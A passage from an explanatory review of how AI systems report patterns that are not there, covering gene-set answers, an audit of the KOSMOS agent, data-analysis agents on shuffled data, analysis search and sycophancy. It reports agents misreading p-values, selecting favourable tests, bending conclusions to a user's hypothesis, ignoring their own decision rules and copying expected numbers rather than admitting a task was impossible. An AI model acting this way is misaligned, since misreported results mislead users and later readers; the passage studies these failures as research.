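GPT-4.1 described 93.8% of the unsupported pathways cautiously, compared with 91.2% of the supported ones, so a reader could not have told them apart by the wording. Its answers also depended on the order of the genes, which has no biological meaning. When Ye shuffled the order in 60 of the sets, GPT-4.1 returned the same pathways only 27% of the time.

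These sets all contained at least one real pathway, so they do not show how often GPT-4.1 would decline a random set. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal more directly in 27 models, though with questions about single genes. Where the databases had no entry, the correct response was "no right answer". Huang and colleagues built this test after noticing that models often invented descriptions of genes with sparse or incomplete entries. A missing entry is weaker evidence of absence than a random draw, because a fact may be known but not yet recorded.

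Some newer tools tie the model's answer to evidence that people can check. GeneAgent, which the NIH announced in 2025, checks its claims against curated databases. *Brieflow* describes a tool that bases its confidence on the share of genes that the model classifies as established members of the pathway.

### An audit of an AI scientist

Researchers can also use random genes to test claims about what genes predict. KOSMOS is an autonomous system, built on language models, that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, November 2025) audited three of its hypotheses about radiation, using the same public datasets as KOSMOS.

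KOSMOS's first claim was that the activity of five damage-response genes before radiation predicts how strongly a cell's p53 system responds. The p53 protein switches on protective genes after DNA damage. The second claim was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly radiation turns certain groups of genes down or up in breast cancer cells. The third was that the activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

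For each claim, Nusrat and Nusrat calculated the effect, then repeated the calculation with thousands of random genes or random gene sets of the same size. The p-value is the share of these random genes or sets that gave an effect at least as strong.

| Claim | Samples | Effect | Random comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 10,000 sets of five | 0.756 |
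| OGT predicts the genes turned down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 10,000 single genes | 0.341 |
| CDO1 predicts the genes turned up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 10,000 single genes | 0.0039 |
| Twelve genes rank patients by risk | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 5,000 sets of twelve | 0.0166 |
| The same genes separate patients by risk | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 5,000 sets of twelve | 0.3738 |

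Concordance is the probability of correctly predicting which of two patients relapses first, so guessing gives 0.5. The hazard ratio means the rate of relapse is 2.46 times as high for each one-unit rise in the 12-gene score.

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the CDO1 claim well supported, the 12-gene claim plausible but uncertain, and the p53 claim false. OGT did not pass, so the results for the second hypothesis were mixed.

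### How an impressive correlation becomes ordinary

To test the p53 claim, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of the five genes in each cell line before radiation. They measured the p53 response as the average rise in nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after radiation. Across the four cell lines, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.40. They then replaced the five genes with random ones 10,000 times, keeping the p53 responses the same. About three quarters of the random sets gave a correlation at least as strong, whether positive or negative.

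Counting gives almost the same answer. Four cell lines can come in only 24 orders. If d is the difference between a line's two ranks, the rank correlation for four lines is

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 10.

Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect match gives two differences of 1, so ρ is 0.8. The table shows how many of the 24 orders produce a correlation of a given strength, positive or negative.

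| Strength of correlation | Number of orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 18 | 75% |
| 0.6 or more | 10 | 42% |
| 0.8 or more | 8 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 8% |

With four cell lines, a third of all possible orders give a correlation at least as strong as 0.8. Even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of about 0.08, so four cell lines could not have supported the claim at the 5% level. The claim is therefore unsupported, though this does not show that it is false.

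Larger samples remove this problem but not another one. Suppose the activity of every gene has a correlation of 0.3 with how fast a tumour grows, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. Averaging 12 genes cancels much of the noise, so the average has a correlation with growth of

0.3 / √(0.3² + (1 − 0.3²)/12) ≈ 0.74.

If growth correlates at 0.5 with the risk of relapse and is the only link between the genes and relapse, the average correlates at about 0.37 with that risk. In 250 patients, a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than once in a million. The pattern is real, but any other 12 genes would predict relapse equally well. Scoring random sets of 12 genes would reveal this, but shuffling would not, as with the light in the leaf photographs.

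Not all real genes follow growth, but enough do that a random set of genes can be associated with patients' outcomes. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) compared 47 published sets of genes with random sets of the same sizes. They confirmed that 42 of the 47 were associated with outcomes, but only 18 did better than at least 95% of the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. According to *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks*, they linked the success of random sets to genes involved in cell growth. They also tested sets unrelated to cancer, including one for laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice.

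One reply, in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, is that a random gene set that does well in one group of patients will fail in others. The paper describes a computer search that found gene sets with hazard ratios above 20 in one group, but these sets were useless in other groups. Testing on new patients catches sets that fit chance patterns in one dataset, but it would not catch a set that works because it tracks growth, since growth matters in other patients too.

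### What the successful claims still have to show

CDO1 did better than all but 39 of the 10,000 random genes. If KOSMOS chose CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for strong correlations in the same 16 cell lines, it would be expected to find a gene in the top 0.4%. The random-gene test does not correct for that selection. CDO1 might also just be a marker of basal-like breast cancer, a subtype in which the group of genes it predicts is prominent. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that tests on new data or in the laboratory would be better, and that their own analysis cannot establish causes.

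The concordance and hazard ratio results for the 12 genes may differ partly because the hazard ratio depends on the units of the score. Doubling every patient's score leaves the ranking unchanged but halves the logarithm of the hazard ratio. Random sets whose averages vary little between patients can therefore have large hazard ratios without separating patients any better. Nusrat and Nusrat don't describe putting the scores on a common scale, so the concordance result is more informative. It still needs to be tested on other patients, especially if KOSMOS used these patients to choose the genes.

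Nusrat and Nusrat also warn that their control wrongly treats genes as interchangeable. Genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall in activity together, so their average closely follows one biological process, while the average of a random set mixes many. A real pathway may therefore predict the outcome better than most random sets just because its genes act together, even if many other pathways would predict it equally well. Comparisons between single genes have a similar problem, because a gene that is barely active in the cells under study gives mostly noise and is easy to outperform.

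A stricter control would draw random genes that match the proposed ones in activity level or in number of known connections to other genes, as Nusrat and Nusrat suggest for future work. Another option is to compare the proposed set with other real pathways of the same size. If half of those predict relapse equally well, the proposed set is not unusual, even if it beats 98% of random sets.

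## Data-analysis agents given shuffled data or experiments with no effect

KOSMOS is a data-analysis agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code to answer a question about a dataset. Nusrat and Nusrat had to audit its claims without knowing which were true. To measure how often such agents report false patterns, researchers can instead give them data with every relationship removed.

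In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that newer models have since overtaken, on shuffled data. They used 11 datasets from published studies, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether footballers with dark skin get more red cards than those with light skin. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column separately. It scored each answer from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

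The instructions required the agent to consider statistical significance and to answer "no" if it lacked evidence of a relationship, so they did not presuppose an effect.

Every run also included one of five changes that should not affect a careful analyst. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the names, or began the question by strongly stating that the answer was "yes" or that it was "no".

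### Two checks on the agent's answers

The "Yes check" tests whether the agent's average score on the original data is reliably above 50. Rewolinski and colleagues drew 100 scores at random from the 100 runs, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times, and a dataset passed if fewer than 5% of the averages were 50 or lower. The check measures how consistent the agent is, so an agent that misread the data the same way every time and scored it above 50 would still pass.

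The "Overlap check" compares the scores on the original data with those on the shuffled data. Suppose 90 of the original runs score between 60 and 80 and the other ten between 20 and 40, while all the shuffled runs score between 20 and 40. The overlap is then 0.1, because 10% of the original runs score in the same range as the shuffled runs. The researchers compared smooth curves instead of ranges. A dataset passed if the overlap was below 0.2.

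| Question | Average score, original | Average score, shuffled | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do students give better-looking teachers higher ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
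| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher get better results? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
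| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the one about schools passed only one. On the schools data, the agent's average score fell from 55.8 to 17.3 when Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled the columns. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the agent's "yes" may not be grounded in the data. Scores for the original and shuffled data overlapped because the agent often gave the original data low scores too. Its answers were inconsistent, but there is little sign that it said "yes" regardless of the data.

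Rewolinski and colleagues also describe the five datasets that failed both checks as having no signal. For affairs and reading speed, the agent's scores were lower on the original data than on the shuffled data. The questions are about an effect in one direction, but the relationship in the data runs the other way.

### The usual answer on shuffled data

The agent usually answered "no" for shuffled data. Its average score was below 32 for every dataset and about 24 overall. A score somewhat above zero is reasonable, since a weak effect may not be visible in a small dataset.

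Rewolinski and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,100 shuffled runs scored above 50, but the averages and standard deviations set a limit. If the scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the share above 50 is at most

s² / (s² + (50 − m)²).

For the footballers, m is 23.2 and s is 5.44, so at most 4% of the runs could have scored above 50. The limit is under 8% for six of the datasets, but much higher for tooth loss (33%), affairs (49%) and children's choices (54%), where the scores varied more. Over all 11 datasets, at most 18% of the shuffled runs could have ended in a "yes". The true share is probably much lower, because a dataset reaches its limit only if every "yes" is barely above 50 and all the other scores are identical.

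The target false-positive rate for an agent isn't zero, since even a careful analyst who tests each shuffled table once at the 5% level will report an effect in about 5% of them.

The agent was less cautious about effects that were real but tiny. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the outcomes with artificial ones in which the other columns explained 1% of the variation. The agent's average score then rose above 50 on the footballer and mortgage data. Explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which is significant at the 5% level in a table of about 400 rows. The "yes" is correct that some relationship exists, but a school or bank might gain little from acting on it.

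### Misread p-values and favourable tests

Rewolinski and colleagues attribute most of the "yes" answers on shuffled data to two faults, one of which is misreading p-values. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of those with children had had an affair in the past year. The agent correctly calculated a p-value of 0.78 for the difference, and 0.87 after adjusting for age, religion and other factors. It then wrote that the data "provide evidence" that having children is associated with fewer affairs, and gave a score of 80.

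The agent made the same mistake in a run on the tooth data. None of its three comparisons between humans and other primates was significant, and chimpanzees and bonobos had lost slightly more teeth than humans. The agent still concluded that humans tend to lose more teeth and gave a score of 60. In both cases the calculations contradicted the conclusion, much as the five integers contradicted o3's rule about reversed digits.

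The other fault is selection, in which the agent runs several tests and relies on the most favourable one. In one run on the shuffled data about children, the agent found no effect of age (p-values of about 0.50 and 0.76) and no differences between the eight research sites in how often children followed anyone else's choice. But it did find that several sites differed in how often children followed the majority, with the smallest p-value at about 0.006, and it gave a score of 70.

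An analysis of this kind normally compares every site with the same reference site. If the reference site is unusual by chance, many of the comparisons come out significant together. Several significant differences may therefore have a single cause, even though they look more convincing than one. A single test of whether the sites differ at all would have avoided this problem.

The last of the four printed examples is less clearly a fault. In shuffled data from 84 nut-cracking sessions, the agent found that males worked at half the rate of females, with a p-value of 0.012. Age and help had no significant effect, and a simpler model showed no significant effects. The agent called its answer "a weak yes" and gave a score of 60. The result is still significant after correcting for three factors, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, but not after also correcting for both models,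 which lowers it to about 0.008. The question also asked about all three factors without saying whether one was enough for a "yes".

### Stated confidence and human analysts

An agent could warn users about its unreliable conclusions if it could identify them. To test whether it could, Rewolinski and colleagues had a second copy of the agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would score higher. The rank correlation between these estimates and the share of runs that actually scored higher was only 0.34 for the original data and 0.18 for the shuffled data.

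The figure for shuffled data may make the agent look worse than it is. Scores for several shuffled datasets had a standard deviation of only about five points, so the second copy had to guess whether a typical score was nearer 22 or 27, which matters little when both mean "no". Still, the estimates mostly fell between 30 and 70, so a user could rarely tell from them that a strong "yes" was a fluke.

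A single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11 original datasets, including the six that failed at least one check. Repeating the analysis is more informative. For eight of the datasets, ten or fewer runs gave the same classification as 100 runs at least 95% of the time. The schools and mortgage datasets needed many more runs because the agent's average was close to 50.

Human analysts also disagree. In a 2018 study, 29 teams analysed the same data on red cards. For Rewolinski and colleagues, three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the scale used for the agent. They gave 76% of the reports a score above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. With 29 reports, the human figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the gap may be due to chance. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, whereas the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. The comparison covers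 only disagreement, because nobody gave the human teams shuffled data to test for false positives.

### Searching for a better analysis

In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much selection alone raises the false positive rate. They took real records of racing drivers, online advertisements, books on Amazon and users of a beer review site, and randomly assigned each driver, advertisement, book or user to a "treatment" or "control" group. The treatment did nothing, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive.

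Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments. In each of ten rounds, a model chose which facts about the past to adjust for. A book that sold well last year will probably sell well this year, so adjusting for past sales makes the comparison more precise. Random assignment ensures that an adjustment chosen in advance is fair on average. But each adjustment gives a slightly different p-value, and the models saw the p-values before choosing which analysis to report.

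| Procedure | False positives, range across models | False positives, all models |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis only, with no search | Not given | 7.5% |
| Ten rounds on the complete data | 9.6% to 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Each analysis fixed before new data arrive | 5.4% to 7.9% | 6.8% |

He and colleagues counted how often the reported 95% confidence interval excluded zero, equivalent to a p-value below 0.05. The software calculated the intervals, so the models couldn't add to the count by misreading a p-value, and the rise from 7.5% to 11.1% comes from the search.

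The differences between models are too small to rank them. With 240 experiments, a measured rate of 11% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the models' false positive counts under the search ranged only from 23 to 30.

The 7.5% is harder to interpret, because an analysis with no search should give 5%. Bad luck may explain much of the excess. The models probably analysed the same 240 random assignments, in which case an unlucky set would raise all their rates together. In a larger check by He and colleagues, with 2,000 new assignments and a real effect, the intervals from the procedure that fixes each analysis in advance missed the true value about 5% of the time, as they should. He and colleagues describe the search as doubling the expected 5%, but it raised the rate by about half compared with the models' own first analyses.

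Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 40% of the time. The observed rate was much lower because the ten analyses used the same outcomes and the same groups, and differed only in their adjustments. An analyst who could also change the outcome, drop some of the data or look at subgroups would have more ways to find a significant result.

### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

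He and colleagues propose a remedy called Lock Before Reveal, which lets a model learn from the results without choosing its analysis to suit them. The software divides the experiment into ten batches. The model must commit to an analysis before the software reveals each batch. The software then applies that analysis to the batch and permanently records the result. The model can use what it has seen to improve its analysis of later batches. The final estimate combines the recorded results from all ten.

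The method works because the coin tosses in a new batch can't have influenced an analysis chosen before anyone saw them. Whatever the model chooses, its estimate for that batch is correct on average:

E[estimate for batch t | everything known before batch t] = true effect in batch t.

The average of such estimates is also correct on average, so the guarantee holds even if the model is trying to get a significant result. The guarantee depends on the order of events. When He and colleagues applied each analysis that the models had proposed under this rule to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

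A more familiar safeguard is to search for an analysis in one part of the data and test it in another. In He and colleagues' experiments, reserving three batches for the search lost more precision than the better analysis gained. The confidence intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment, while those of an agent using Lock Before Reveal were 13% to 17% narrower.

The guarantee requires random assignment with known probabilities. It doesn't cover hospital records, where treated patients may have been sicker to begin with. The software must also be able to withhold data from the agent, which is impossible if the agent starts with the complete file.

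### Choosing the wrong test

An agent can also get a false positive from a single test if the test doesn't suit the data. In one case from *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 looked for a link between the number of mutations in a tumour and the tumour's purity. The model identified a few tumours with extreme values but used linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant association that a rank-based test did not find.

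An invented example shows why the choice between ordinary and rank correlation matters. Nine tumours have the values 1 to 9 on each of two measures, paired so that the correlation is zero. A tenth tumour has the value 100 on both. Including it raises the ordinary correlation to 0.99. With ranks, the tenth tumour is only one place above the next highest value on each measure, and the correlation is 0.27, which is not significant.

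Miao and colleagues built P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, to measure such errors. An agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a test, runs it and decides whether the result is significant at the 5% level. The reference answers come from rerunning analyses from publications or teaching materials. The stricter score in the table also requires the agent's p-value to be close to the reference value.

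| Model | Easy: correct decision | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: correct decision | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Fisher-R1-14B is the Qwen model in the row above after further training. Miao and colleagues generated 8,642 practice tasks with simulated data, including some with no effect. They first trained the model to imitate successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then let it attempt tasks and rewarded it according to the result. The reward for a valid answer was

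0.9 × e^(−|z − z*|) + 0.1 × c,

where c is 1 for the correct decision and 0 otherwise. The numbers z and z* express the model's p-value and the correct one as distances from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations and up to a maximum of 5. If the correct p-value is 0.40, reporting 0.30 earns 0.84, while reporting 0.03 earns 0.24. This training objective gives the model no incentive to find an effect where there is none.

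However, most of the improvement had little to do with judgement. Miao and colleagues compared the smaller, 7-billion-parameter versions of both models on one attempt at each task. Training cut operational failures from 185 to 36, but it cut wrong choices of method only from 50 to 29.

The scores also don't measure how often a model finds an effect that isn't there, because they combine false positives with missed effects. The stricter score penalises any method that gives a different p-value from the published analysis, even if the method is defensible. Each task has a single hypothesis, so neither the benchmark nor the training covers selection among many tests.

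### Pressure from the user

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the influence of anything other than the evidence, such as pressure to get a particular result. The user is an obvious source of such pressure on a language model. Sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer the user appears to want, could lead a model to report a null result as a positive one.

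A user's stated opinion made little difference to GPT-5.2-Codex. In runs on the original data, the five kinds of change, including statements that the answer was "yes" or "no", accounted for less than 6% of the variation in scores for each dataset. With 20 runs of each kind, chance alone would account for about 4%.

Direct requests for a particular result can have a larger effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data were real, not null, and 73 human teams had already analysed them, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

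Each agent did the analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt, 20 times after being told it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis, and 20 times after being told to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues), gives the full results.

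| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, stated belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code, asked for supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, stated belief | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex, asked for supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

When the prompt asked for supporting results, Claude Code's conclusions changed far more than its calculations. The number of favourable conclusions rose from two to 18, while the share of favourable estimates rose by about seven percentage points, which could be chance with so few runs. Codex changed little under either prompt.

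Missing decision rules can't be the main explanation for Claude Code's shift, although Alizadeh and colleagues say they are. By their own counts, 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt stated in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being significant. Only eight did when the prompt asked for supporting results. None of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt concluded in favour, but at least six of the eight under the other prompt did. Perhaps the agent often ignored its rules, since the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

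Claude Code was arguably following instructions, since the user had asked it to select favourable results. The user would know how the conclusion was reached, but someone who later read only the conclusion would not. Less direct requests can also lead agents to select results. He and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Asher and others, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, which found that agents' safeguards against seeking significant results fail when the user reframes the request.

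An agent may also give an expected answer when nobody asks it to. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older versions of the same agents. The agents received the data and code from 54 published papers and were asked to reproduce the results. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised all ten in each of three attempts. When the researchers also supplied the published papers, Claude Code recognised the impossible tasks only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. On the full set of tasks, however, having the papers made both agents slightly more accurate.

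### Data labelled by a language model

A false finding can also originate in how the data are labeled, before the analysis starts. Researchers often have language models label texts, for example by marking which social media posts are angry, and then test whether the labels differ between groups. Rewolinski and colleagues cite Baumann and others (2025), who call the resulting risk of false conclusions "large language model hacking".

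Suppose 20% of the posts in each of two towns are angry, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them. It also mislabels 5% of the calm posts from the first town as angry, and 10% of those from the second, where people use more slang. The labelled share of angry posts is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% in the first town, and
0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 26% in the second.

With 2,000 posts from each town, a difference of four percentage points has a p-value of about 0.003. The analyst chose the right test and ran it only once, but the towns don't differ. More posts would make the false result more significant. As with the leaf photographs, shuffling the labels would not expose the error. To find it, the researchers would have to label a random sample of posts from each town by hand and compare the model's error rates in the two towns.

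## Inductive bias, training objective or prompting: comparing the explanations

Inductive bias, the training objective and the prompt could each make a network report a pattern that isn't there. They are as easy to confuse as bad labels, a misread p-value and a choice among ten analyses, which can all produce the same false effect but need different remedies. However, the three explanations make different predictions, and several experiments changed only one factor at a time.

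### A preference for simple functions

No network can learn from examples without preferring some patterns to others. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that turns seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, and the network is trained on the correct outputs for 64 of them. About 18 billion billion rules (2^64) fit these examples, and for any unseen combination, exactly half of those rules give yes. Picking one of these rules at random would predict the outputs for unseen combinations no better than tossing a coin. Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems.

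Neural networks tend toward simple functions, and a single unit can show how this can happen. The unit has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if ux + vy + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If u, v and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to a binary output.

| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
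| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, such as "x and y" or "not x" | 1 each |
| "Exactly one of x and y", "both or neither", "not both" | 0 |

A random setting gives a constant output 59% of the time, although only two of the 16 functions are constant. Larger networks can compute all 16, but random settings don't produce them equally often.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that for many networks the probability of getting a function f from random weights obeys

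P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1 and b is 0, a function that takes 10 bits to describe has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a probability of at most about 1 in a billion.

The formula sets only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that simple functions are common. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tried up to ten billion random settings of a small network with seven inputs. Some functions came up many times, and all the frequent ones were simple. If all 2^128 possible functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice.

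Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this preference matters after training. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting some networks from more widely spread weights to weaken the preference. The ordinary networks most often learned a rule simpler than the true one. Those with the weaker preference typically learned one that was too complex, and made many more mistakes when the true rule was simple. Both kinds did badly when the true rule was very complex.

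Language models have a similar preference. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured the probabilities that versions of GPT-3 gave to number sequences produced by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. The probability fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller ones. GPT-2 with random weights already produced simpler sequences than coin tosses would, often by repeating itself, and training strengthened this preference.

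### Whether simplicity causes false rules or prevents them

A preference for simplicity should often prevent false rules. For the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 gave a rule about reversed digits that gets only the second number right. A full description of the series would have to state this rule and then correct it three times, which takes longer than listing the numbers. A learner that always chose the shortest description would answer "random" and would not propose rules based on tarot cards or telephone codes.

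A bias toward simplicity is a better explanation when a simple rule nearly fits, as when o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as adding eight each time. It is also consistent with the guessing game in which three recent models saw 15, 39 and 35 and settled on odd numbers. Shortcut features may be another example. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a hard problem probably relies on a superficial feature of the dataset. It proposes training a small network first as a test. If that network does well, the data may contain a shortcut.

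A network's preference for simple functions could also apply to its behaviour as a whole. "Always give a rule" is a simpler policy than "give a rule if one fits, and otherwise say there is none". If every training example has a rule, both policies fit the examples equally well, so the network should learn the simpler one. This is the strongest argument that inductive bias causes false rules, but it is hard to test separately from the effect of the training objective, because an objective that never penalises false rules would produce the same behaviour.

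A network's inductive bias also does not prevent it from fitting random labels. Goldblum and colleagues proved that no classifier can fit random labels much better than guessing if the dataset is large enough compared with the classifier's description. But the CIFAR-10 network that memorised 50,000 random labels had about 53 million bits of weights, and for a network that size the theorem rules out a perfect fit only above about 16 million images.

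Most of this evidence comes from small networks or old language models. In an earlier version of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from inductive biases other than simplicity.

### Scores that reward guessing

Whether a language model reports a false pattern depends on which continuation its training has made most likely. A model that predicts the next word always produces some continuation, but this alone doesn't explain false patterns, because "there is no pattern" is also a continuation. Similarly, Whisper's decoder can end a transcript before writing a word.

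In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain errors in a way that doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time. They prove that a model trained to imitate a large body of text, as in the first stage of training, will make errors wherever it can't tell valid statements from invalid ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This explains invented facts better than it explains false patterns, because a model asked about five integers has all the evidence in its prompt.

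Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" if it knew. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so the phrase "if you know" was not enough to keep it from answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's error to the model being poorly suited to the task.

They argue that such errors survive later training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

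They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | t = 50%, penalty 1 | t = 75%, penalty 3 | t = 90%, penalty 9 |
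|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The argument needs adjusting for null data, where "there is no pattern" is the right answer and not an admission of ignorance. Among series in which a model has looked for a rule and found none, let q be the share that really have no rule, and let g be the probability that a guess is right when there is one. Answering "no rule" scores q on average, while guessing scores (1 − q)g. Guessing therefore scores higher only if q is less than g/(1 + g), which is 4.8% when g is 5%.

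If a test contains no null data, q (the share of unsolved series that are random) is zero, and guessing a rule is always the better strategy. But if just one in ten of the unsolved series were random, "no rule" would be the better answer, even without a special penalty for wrong guesses. Adding null data to ordinary tests might therefore reduce false patterns as much as changing how the tests are scored.

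Kalai and colleagues show what kind of answer scoring rewards, but not how much scoring contributes to any particular model's behaviour. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It reports that training a model to reason with rewards only for right answers often makes its confidence less accurate and increases wrong answers on other kinds of problem. Its remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to include a Brier score in the reward, which penalises the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. This trains a model to state accurately how confident it is in its guesses, but does not necessarily stop it from guessing.

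### Requests that take a pattern for granted

If models give false rules because the request implies that a rule exists, rewording the request to remove that implication should prevent most of the false rules without any change to the weights. In that case, models would probably also accept false premises in other subjects.

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tests models on arithmetic problems that contradict themselves, where the right response is to point out the contradiction. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, went along with the false premise in 36.03% of them. Among the problems the researchers judged it competent to handle, the rate was 70.24%. These figures imply that it was competent on at most 51% of the problems and failed more often on those than on the rest. Lack of skill therefore can't be the main reason, although the size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers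 judged competence. *BrokenMath* (2025) documents similar behaviour in more advanced mathematics, where models supply proofs of false theorems.

The arithmetic study also found that training on human preferences increased the problem, as did SimPO, another preference-training method. The prompt supplies the false premise, but training affects how readily the model accepts it. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced the problem.

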